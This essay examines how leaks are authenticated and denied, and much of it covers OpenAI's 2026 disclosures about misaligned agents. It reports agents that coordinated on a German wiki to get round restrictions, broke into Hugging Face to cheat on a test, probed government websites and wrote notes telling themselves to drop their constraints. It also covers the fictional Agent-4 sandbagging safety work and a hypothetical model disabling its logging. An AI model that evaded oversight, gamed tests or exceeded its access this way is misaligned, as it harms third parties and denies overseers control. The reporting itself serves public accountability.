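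Corroboration means finding support that does not depend on the document. Reporters can ask the people who received an email whether they have the same text, or check a meeting against travel records. Records on other people's systems are especially useful because the organisation under suspicion does not control them. An example is the public traces left in 2026 by agents from the AI company OpenAI.

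Even one good check can outweigh a denial. Suppose the reader who was left 73% sure that the document is genuine learns that it passed a test that 95% of genuine documents and only 5% of fakes pass. She should now be about 98% sure.

### The Macron campaign's decoys

On the evening of May 5, 2017, two days before the final round of the French presidential election, about nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared online. Just before a legal ban on campaigning took effect at midnight, the campaign said that hackers had broken into several staff members' email accounts weeks earlier. It also said that the people spreading the files had added many false documents to sow doubt, but it did not say which ones. The electoral commission asked news organisations not to publish the material.

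Some of the false material may have come from the campaign. Mounir Mahjoubi, its digital director, said that staff had expected an attack, created false accounts with false contents as traps, and entered invented passwords on the hackers' fake login pages. They wanted to slow the hackers down by forcing them to check what they had stolen. The decoys also gave journalists a reason to check every file before using it, and they had only a few hours to do so before the ban.

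That July, WikiLeaks published 71,848 emails from the leak and said it had verified 21,075 of them, about 29%, by their signatures. The rest could also be genuine, since many real emails have no signature that can still be checked. So the campaign's warning was reasonable advice about the batch, but readers could not use it to decide whether to believe any particular email.

Planting decoys is a defensible way to protect a private mailbox, but it also lets the victim of a hack cast doubt on genuine emails without lying about any of them. Macron led the polls comfortably before the leak and won with 66% of the vote, so the result does not show whether the decoys helped him. In 2025 the French government blamed the hack on Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

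### The letter about Hunter Biden's emails

On October 14, 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had apparently left at a repair shop in Delaware. In one email, an adviser to Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company that employed Hunter, thanked him for the chance to meet his father. The *Post* had received a copy of the hard drive from Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer.

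Five days later 51 former intelligence officials, including James Clapper, Leon Panetta and John Brennan, released a public letter. They wrote that the emails' arrival "has all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and did "not have evidence of Russian involvement". They based their suspicion on experience, including Russia's use of stolen emails in 2016 and Giuliani's dealings with a Ukrainian legislator tied to Russian intelligence.

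The letter was therefore about who might be behind the emails and left open whether they were real. Many people took it as a conclusion that Russia was involved. *Politico* published it under a headline saying that the story "is Russian disinfo", and Biden cited the former officials in a debate with Trump on October 22 to dismiss the laptop as a Russian plant. John Ratcliffe, then the Director of National Intelligence, disagreed with the letter and said that no intelligence supported the idea of a Russian disinformation campaign. The FBI, which had held the laptop since December 2019, said it had nothing to add.

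Later evidence went against the signers' suspicion. In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that two security experts had examined a copy of the drive and verified nearly 22,000 emails by their cryptographic signatures, including the one from the Burisma adviser. They could not verify most of the roughly 129,000 emails, partly because several people had handled the drive carelessly and added folders, but they found no clear evidence of tampering. In June 2024 an FBI agent testified at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges that the laptop was his and that she had seen no sign of tampering. Nobody has publicly produced evidence that Russia was involved in releasing the laptop's contents.

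Critics also have a fair complaint about the letter's origin. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA who organised it, told congressional investigators in 2023 that a call from Antony Blinken, then a Biden campaign adviser, had prompted him to write it. Morell said he wanted to warn the public about Russia and to help Biden win. Blinken has said he did not ask for the letter.

The signers had no access to the laptop and openly said what they did not know, and their suspicion was reasonable given what had happened in 2016. But their caveats did little to limit how others used the letter, and experienced officials could have predicted that so close to an election. The dispute also confused whether the emails were genuine with whether Joe Biden had done anything improper, which needs separate evidence. Cryptographic signatures showed that many of the emails were genuine, but not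 that he had acted improperly.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by calling true evidence fake. They were mainly worried about deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) provided the first experimental evidence of the dividend, from five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults.

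Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants read a transcript and others watched a video. The researchers then randomly assigned them a response from the politician, which the researchers had written:

- **Uncertainty:** the story is false, and "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there".
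- **Rallying:** the story is false, and the politician's opponents would say anything to cause harm.
- **Comparison:** no response at all or, in one experiment, an apology or a plain denial.

Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

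| Study | People | Format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2021) | 2,503 | Text or video | Text: support rose by 0.19 (uncertainty) and 0.15 (rallying). Video: no reliable change |
| 2 (spring 2021) | 2,518 | Text | A fact-check removed a small gain of 0.08 from the uncertainty response |
| 3 (October 2021) | 2,996 | Text | The uncertainty response beat an apology by 0.10. A plain denial did not reliably beat one |
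| 4 (November 2022) | 4,432 | Text or video | Text: support rose by 0.24 (uncertainty) and 0.21 (rallying). Video: only rallying worked, by 0.14 |
| 5 (November 2022) | 2,838 | Text | Belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to 36% (uncertainty) and 35% (rallying) |

In the first study, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a claim of misinformation. The false claims even worked on supporters of the other party, though generally less well.

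Mentioning misinformation may have been little more effective than an ordinary lie. In the third study, the uncertainty response did slightly better than a plain denial, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on fact-checking is also weak, because the gain that the fact-check removed was itself only borderline.

It is also unclear whether the claims worked by changing what people believed. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no reliable effect on belief in the scandal, but Study 5, which asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, did find one. Some people may have supported a politician for fighting back while still thinking the story was true.

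Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. In the text version, the politician only had to say that a story was false, whereas in the video version he had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake. According to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the experiments also ran before AI tools for making realistic fakes became widely popular.

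A newer experiment suggests that false claims of fakery can work against video too. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated leadership ability at 4.4 out of 7 for one politician and 4.1 for the other, compared with about 3.0 after an apology. They were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

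This experiment does not overturn the earlier finding. Its participants were mostly students, and it compared the deepfake claim only with an apology confirming that the politician had been drunk, whereas the earlier studies compared the claim with silence. Only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings came from people's doubts about the video, so much of the rest may reflect their negative reaction to the apology.

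Video also seems to have more effect than text when the material really is fake. In an experiment with 2,085 people, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos of a scandal damaged a politician's reputation but text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage.

All these experiments used politicians' scandals, not state secrets. A leaked memo is closer to the text condition, in which false claims worked best. But the American researchers removed the names of news outlets from their materials, whereas newspapers that publish real leaks often say they have checked the documents. Participants also saw the politician's response almost immediately, while a government may have to keep up its denial for months as reporters find more evidence.

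### When AI can write the document

A long document in the right official style used to be modest evidence that it was genuine, because faking one took skill and inside knowledge. Suppose a reader thinks a leaked memo is 50% likely to be genuine, and that 95% of genuine memos but only 10% of forgeries look right to an expert. A memo that looks right is then about 90% likely to be genuine. If AI raises the share of convincing forgeries to 95%, looking right is no longer evidence that the memo is genuine, and the reader's estimate should stay at 50%.

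*Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the same argument about scientific papers, whose polish is no longer a sign that the work behind them is real. It cites an early study in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written abstracts for genuine ones, and AI models have improved greatly since. Real text may not look more authentic than AI-generated text. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, describes a study in which people preferred the AI's answers to the politicians' own.

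AI makes it easy to write a fake memo, but a forger still has to plant a copy in a recipient's old mailbox or an entry in an agency's logs. Authentication will therefore depend more on signatures, earlier copies and witnesses, and less on whether the text sounds right. This favours governments, because they hold most of the logs. American officials used their logs to charge Teixeira, but an agency that wants to call a document fake can keep its logs secret.

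A false claim of forgery can also help the person making it even if nobody believes it. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that a person confronted with evidence can call it AI-generated to make the other side prove that it is authentic. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers the same tactic at the International Criminal Court, where a commander recorded giving an unlawful order might say that his voice was cloned. Some such claims will be true, so judges should not simply ignore them, but they can ask for a specific reason to doubt the recording before making the other side spend months defending it.

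Journalists can ask the government whether a document is genuine, but this can expose the source. In 2017 the news site The Intercept obtained a secret NSA report on Russian hacking and showed a copy to the government to authenticate it. Officials noticed a crease, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The NSA found that six people had printed it and one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the story appeared.

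## How OpenAI answered disclosures about its misaligned agents in 2026

When AI agents misbehaved on a large scale in 2026, most of the official answers came from a company, OpenAI, rather than a government. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing large numbers of them. Some filled a stranger's website with messages to each other, and others broke into another company's systems. OpenAI can't classify documents or prosecute people who leak them, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to it. But like a government, it held most of the records, employed most of the witnesses and could choose how much to confirm.

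### The German wiki and the Hugging Face breach

The website was DseWiki, a wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers who later studied the posts think OpenAI had given the agents a harmless exercise, looking up information on the web within a time limit. The agents were only supposed to read websites, but from May 24 they used the wiki to share answers and tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Some impersonated the site's owners. When a moderator started deleting the pages, one agent posted a note saying where to find a backup, according to TechSpot. Counts of the agents' activity range from 15,000 edits to nearly 20,000 posts.

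In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that activity on the wiki peaked between June 16 and 22, that someone visited the site from OpenAI's internet addresses on June 21 and 22, and that the posts then died out.

Meanwhile other agents were using one of OpenAI's internal services as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12. By late May an internal team had noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand any of this, and testing resumed. From July 11 agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, though a few agents declined to take part.

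Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its investigators linked the alarm to the breach the next day, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. OpenAI responded quickly, although Hugging Face had already published its suspicions.

Other episodes took much longer to become public. Australians learned that agents had breached one of their government's websites only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*).

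| What happened | When | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first posted on the German wiki | May 24 | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| An OpenAI team noticed the internal message board | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
| Agents breached an Australian government website | June | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

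### What the August report left out

On August 4, OpenAI reported separate incidents in which its models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests by outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute. On August 26, it released a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. The accompanying summary called the breach a "warning shot" and conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Neither document mentioned the wiki.

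Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation the same day. OpenAI had given them six days of supervised access to material from June 26 to July 13. The wiki posts had stopped on June 22, so the investigators could not have found them in that material. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for starting at June 26, since agents first gained administrator-level access to the internal service that day. METR listed whether the breach was "part of a broader pattern" as an open question.

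OpenAI's summary came close to describing the wiki. In it, OpenAI reported "rare cases" of agents finding unapproved ways to collaborate during training, and gave what it called a hypothetical but highly representative example, in which agents left answers for each other on a shared web page. OpenAI did not disclose in the summary that this had happened to a real website with an owner.

### The reply to Congress and its footnote

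On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and dozens of colleagues sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions. In question 13, Casar (2026) asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, whether in training, evaluation or everyday use. The wiki episode clearly fits that description, but questions 4 and 18 could more easily be read to exclude it. Question 4 concerned models that had reached the internet without permission, and the wiki agents were allowed to read the internet. Question 18 covered similar incidents affecting "other companies", and a volunteer wiki may not count as a company.

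OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. The company wrote that it was building "automated shutdown capabilities" and would monitor its systems more closely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. OpenAI did not hand over the logs the members had asked for.

Whether OpenAI told Congress about the wiki depends on a footnote in that reply. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026) quoted the footnote, which acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count them. Nobody could have learned about the wiki from this footnote. Its dates fit the wiki, but they fit the internal message board equally well, and OpenAI had described that board five days earlier. Judging by Casar's letter, OpenAI's answer was badly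 incomplete, whereas Clapper's answer to the Senate in 2013 was false.

Mowshowitz called the reply a cover-up. That would be fair if the people who wrote it knew about the wiki, which is likely but not certain. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The visits from OpenAI's addresses suggest that somebody there knew in June, since sudden interest in a dormant German wiki is unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI's handling of the internal message board shows that one team could notice something serious without its leaders understanding it. A similar failure could explain OpenAI's silence in June and July better than its reply of August 31, because by then it had spent weeks investigating its agents and Congress had asked it directly.

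OpenAI's rival Anthropic also answered selectively. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), it too withheld its logs and did not answer the question about models acting outside their boundaries.

### Evidence that anyone could inspect

The wiki posts had never been secret, so their discovery was not strictly a leak. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, describes how two outsiders found them in late August, without a tip-off, while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. With two colleagues, they reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On September 4 they published their analysis and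 a tool for searching the posts, and Reuters reported the findings.

OpenAI could not plausibly have called the posts forgeries. Someone else owned the wiki, its history recorded the edits, and any reader could check the researchers' work. Readers could not have done so if the agents had been running on a classified network. A forger would have had to start in May and write thousands of posts on a site that almost nobody visited.

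It was harder to prove whose agents had written the posts. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone could have written that. The researchers had better evidence: traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, page requests from ChatGPT and visits from OpenAI's own addresses. TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed the link, but OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

It remained unclear whose agents had posted on other websites. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had found several more sites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by the next day a group of volunteers thought it had traced agents to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts. The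 volunteers could not tell from the posts which company was running the agents, and OpenAI had so far acknowledged only the German wiki case. Silence was more useful to OpenAI in these other cases, because only the company behind the agents could match the posts to its logs.

### How OpenAI described the wiki incident

OpenAI issued a statement on Saturday, September 5. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed what it called the "wiki incident". It described the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already made public, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define one.

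The claim of similarity was partly right. Agents in both episodes had used message boards to share ways of cheating, and even Mowshowitz agreed that the wiki revealed no new capabilities. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and their message board included many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A reader of the August report could reasonably have concluded that ordinary work was much safer, yet the wiki agents had shared ways of cheating while only looking things up.

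The wiki posts came before the Hugging Face breach, and Von Arx wrote that if OpenAI had disclosed them, "I doubt the Hugging Face hack would have happened". This is hard to establish, because OpenAI continued its tests after a warning from inside the company in late May. Public disclosure might have brought more pressure to stop the tests, or they might have continued anyway.

Stan's criticism is more persuasive. OpenAI had published categories of risk while withholding actual cases. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, for example, it disclosed that the model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but it still had not mentioned the wiki. Researchers and regulators learn a little from a category of risk, but they need to know about the actual case to find out who was affected, how long it went on and whether the company had noticed.

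The argument about missing standards was accurate about American law but explains little, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July and the outside evaluators' incidents in August without any standard.

Reuters' sources also said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan. OpenAI replied that none of its lawyers had pressured the employees. If Nolan's summaries are exact, both statements can be true, because most executives are not lawyers. OpenAI may have been answering a more specific allegation about its lawyers. Outsiders could not check either account, because the employees were anonymous and the conversations were private.

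OpenAI still did not say what it had known about the wiki, or when. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, asked the company when it had learned that agents were using websites to coordinate and why it had not disclosed this. He asked for a reply by September 24, including a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment.

### The reporting framework and later disclosures

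On September 16, OpenAI released its promised standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected behaviour. It also released six reports on cases from the previous six months. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own notes telling it to disregard its normal constraints, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*. In another, an agent that needed a source to cite uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user.

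These were specific cases, which answers part of Stan's complaint. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases meet its threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, had told Nolan that existing American transparency laws would not have covered the wiki or Hugging Face incidents. He wanted legislators to extend them so disclosure would not depend on the company involved.

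On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau. It said it had found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to non-public information. The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce had given OpenAI new details about some agents' activity on government sites (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

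By October 1 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". The number is hard to interpret because the company says a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident. The count might include both sites that an agent broke into and sites whose public pages an agent read in an unexpected way. Still, this was a large change from early September, when OpenAI had acknowledged one wiki.

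In late September, OpenAI also withheld a new version of Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. Withholding a commercially valuable product is stronger evidence that a company takes a problem seriously than publishing a framework, though outsiders could not see the test results behind the decision.

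### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

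OpenAI said the three people it had dismissed had mishandled sensitive information, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to Hugging Face or to communication with METR. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

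Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied misconduct and gave their own version of what each had done.

| Researcher | What the dispute was about | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communication with METR | It was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI granted it for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
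| Balesni | Contact with outsiders about keeping AI systems monitorable | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

They also denied being the source of a September 1 article in *The Information* about a technique that could make Astra harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. That is a plausible reason not to have leaked it, but it doesn't prove that they didn't.

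The dispute is narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI itself had invited METR in, and Korbak and Balesni accept that they shared information with outsiders. The question is whether they went beyond what the company's procedures allowed, and they concede in their letter that the policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Nobody outside can settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. An employer may have good reasons not to publish such material, such as staff privacy, but a general accusation of misconduct is very hard for the accused to rebut.

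Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". The researchers' own defence doesn't fit that description well, because they say their contacts were part of their jobs. Even as whistleblowers, they might not have had legal protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, thought that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as saying that the law probably shouldn't protect sharing with outside safety organisations. Bullock did not conclude that the dismissals were right, since he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom.

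Outsiders had found the wiki without help from anyone at OpenAI, so the dismissals could not weaken the evidence about it. But if the only traces of the next case are inside the company, the dismissals could make it harder to discover. Wang warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The letter asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, and to keep chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Some access evidently continued, as METR has since published results from a three-week test in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

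### What public bodies did

The Education Department gave one of the few direct replies by a government agency to a report about the agents, saying that reviews of its systems had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". This was consistent with Transluce's report, which had said that the attempted hack failed. The quoted statement denied any harm but did not address whether the attempt took place, so a casual reader could easily have taken it as a denial of the whole story.

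The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI on the wiki incident but would not say when the report arrived. The date would show whether OpenAI had told a regulator before the researchers published, while giving Congress only a footnote. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked publicly whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

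The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within two days in the most serious cases and 15 days in others. The office that receives the reports does not publish them. It is not clear whether the law covers these episodes. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is also unclear whether the law covers the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was for internal use and never went on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

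American officials mostly wrote letters at first. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) posted one that several states had sent to OpenAI about Hugging Face on August 4. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) shows that concern in Congress had spread beyond Democrats by September. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incidents on September 30. But OpenAI's reply to Casar had already shown that officials could compel little by letter.

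Two investigations that began around the end of September matter more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. OpenAI must comply with the subpoena or challenge it, so it can't leave questions unanswered. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

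On October 31, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again, this time about the dismissals as well as the incidents. They asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on new models until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Neither the California nor the federal inquiry appears to have published findings by early December 2026.

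## How these responses could weaken a leak about AI misalignment

OpenAI's agents wrote on a public website, so outsiders could check the evidence. If a model misbehaved during classified work, the public would probably learn of it only from an insider, and the government and its supplier would hold nearly all the records. A group of forecasters has imagined a similar leak.

### The leaked memo in "AI 2027"

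AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of a secret model, Agent-4, for AI research. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, almost as if they had been using effort to do the work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Researchers describe their concerns in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

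In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The public, already suspicious of AI, turns against it, encouraged by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain, then announces that the company used to be out of control but that the government has now established oversight.

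The White House responds with a counter-narrative. It accepts the leak as genuine and presents the problem as dealt with, while Agent-4 keeps working. Up to this point, nobody calls the memo a forgery, refuses to confirm that Agent-4 exists or attacks the whistleblower. The scenario in effect assumes that people would believe a leaked memo at once. It also gives the public other reasons for anger, since the article reveals that Agent-4 could help make biological weapons and automate most office jobs. We therefore can't infer much from the backlash about whether people would find evidence of misalignment convincing.

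The story then splits into two endings. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recounts the one in which OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. But a newspaper reader in October could not have known that the memo was right, and an official could have disputed its evidence one item at a time.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that each of three warning signs is three times as likely if it is misaligned as if it is not. Any one sign raises her estimate to 25%, so an official could truthfully say that each sign, taken alone, probably has an innocent explanation. All three together raise her estimate to 75%. The 75% figure holds only if the signs are independent. If one faulty probe produced all three, she should stay at 25%.

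### An imaginary leak from classified work

Suppose an AI company supplies a model to an intelligence agency, which uses it to look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks. In the company's tests, the model sometimes turns off the software that records its actions, without being told to. An employee gives a newspaper a memo, a table of test results and some transcripts, which are records of the model's instructions, written reasoning and actions.

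| Leaked item | What it shows if genuine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A memo from safety researchers, who call the model misaligned and want it suspended | The researchers were worried and told their managers | Whether they were right |
| Results of 1,000 test runs | The model turned off the recording in 20 runs, or 2% | How often it does so in real work |
| Transcripts of 12 of the 20 runs | What the model wrote and did | Why it did so, and whether the 12 runs are typical |

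The leak is invented, but the setting is realistic. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the *New York Times* reported in 2026 that the NSA was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. Current and former officials told the paper that the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The report was about the model's capabilities, not misalignment.

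### How an AI finding becomes a security secret

Before any leak, the government may have persuaded the company to keep its findings secret. Something similar happened in 2026 to research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail how researchers had used one of the company's models to find new attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

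Other findings stayed private for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) begins that summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA asked the companies to pause this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, states that all three did. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

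On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement, which did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

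The rules may become stricter. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. One source added that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

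The government had good reasons for caution. A published method for breaking encryption could expose banks and hospitals before they had time to change their systems, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The NSA also issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian objected that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

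All of this concerned what AI can do, not whether it follows instructions. Nobody has shown that the government has classified evidence of misalignment. But the same record often contains information about both capabilities and misalignment. A transcript of the imaginary model turning off its monitoring also shows how it did so, and a transcript from the agency's real work might name a foreign target. An official could classify the whole record to protect the target, which would also make the evidence of misalignment secret.

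The White House has also withheld AI documents without classifying them. In August 2026 it told reporters it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. It would not disclose the framework's contents, the participating companies or the legal basis, though it reportedly acknowledged the framework was not classified. This account comes from *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement for the nonprofit Protect Democracy. Protect Democracy is suing four federal offices for the records, so the declaration gives one side of the dispute. VandeHei separately reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models in reviews that resembled "a secret regulatory regime".

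### Refusing to confirm that the agency uses the model

When the newspaper asks about the memo, the agency will probably refuse to say whether it uses the model. This is the safest prediction about the imaginary case because the NSA has already responded this way to a request about AI. *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis* (Lassiter) documents a request from a member of the public for NSA records on AI in intelligence gathering, including contracts, training data and ethics policies. The NSA turned down the request in March 2023 and later rejected an appeal, saying it could neither confirm nor deny having such records.

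The NSA would now find such a broad refusal harder to defend. In 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency had used AI for decades and wanted "access to all the models". A court might treat his remarks as an official acknowledgment that the agency has some records on AI, much as Leon Panetta's remarks forced the CIA to admit that it had records on drones. But Kosiba did not say which models the NSA uses or which companies it was talking to, so the agency could still refuse to answer questions about any particular model or company. The leaked memo would not change that, because a leak is not an official acknowledgment.

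A consistent refusal gives readers no reason to doubt the memo, but it stops them from learning whether the agency uses the version that failed the tests, what work that version does, or whether it has ever turned off the recording on a real network. The company may also have to keep quiet if its contract is secret. In 2026 some of the evidence about OpenAI's agents came from organisations whose systems the agents had entered. In this case those organisations would be the agency's targets, and they may not know that anything happened.

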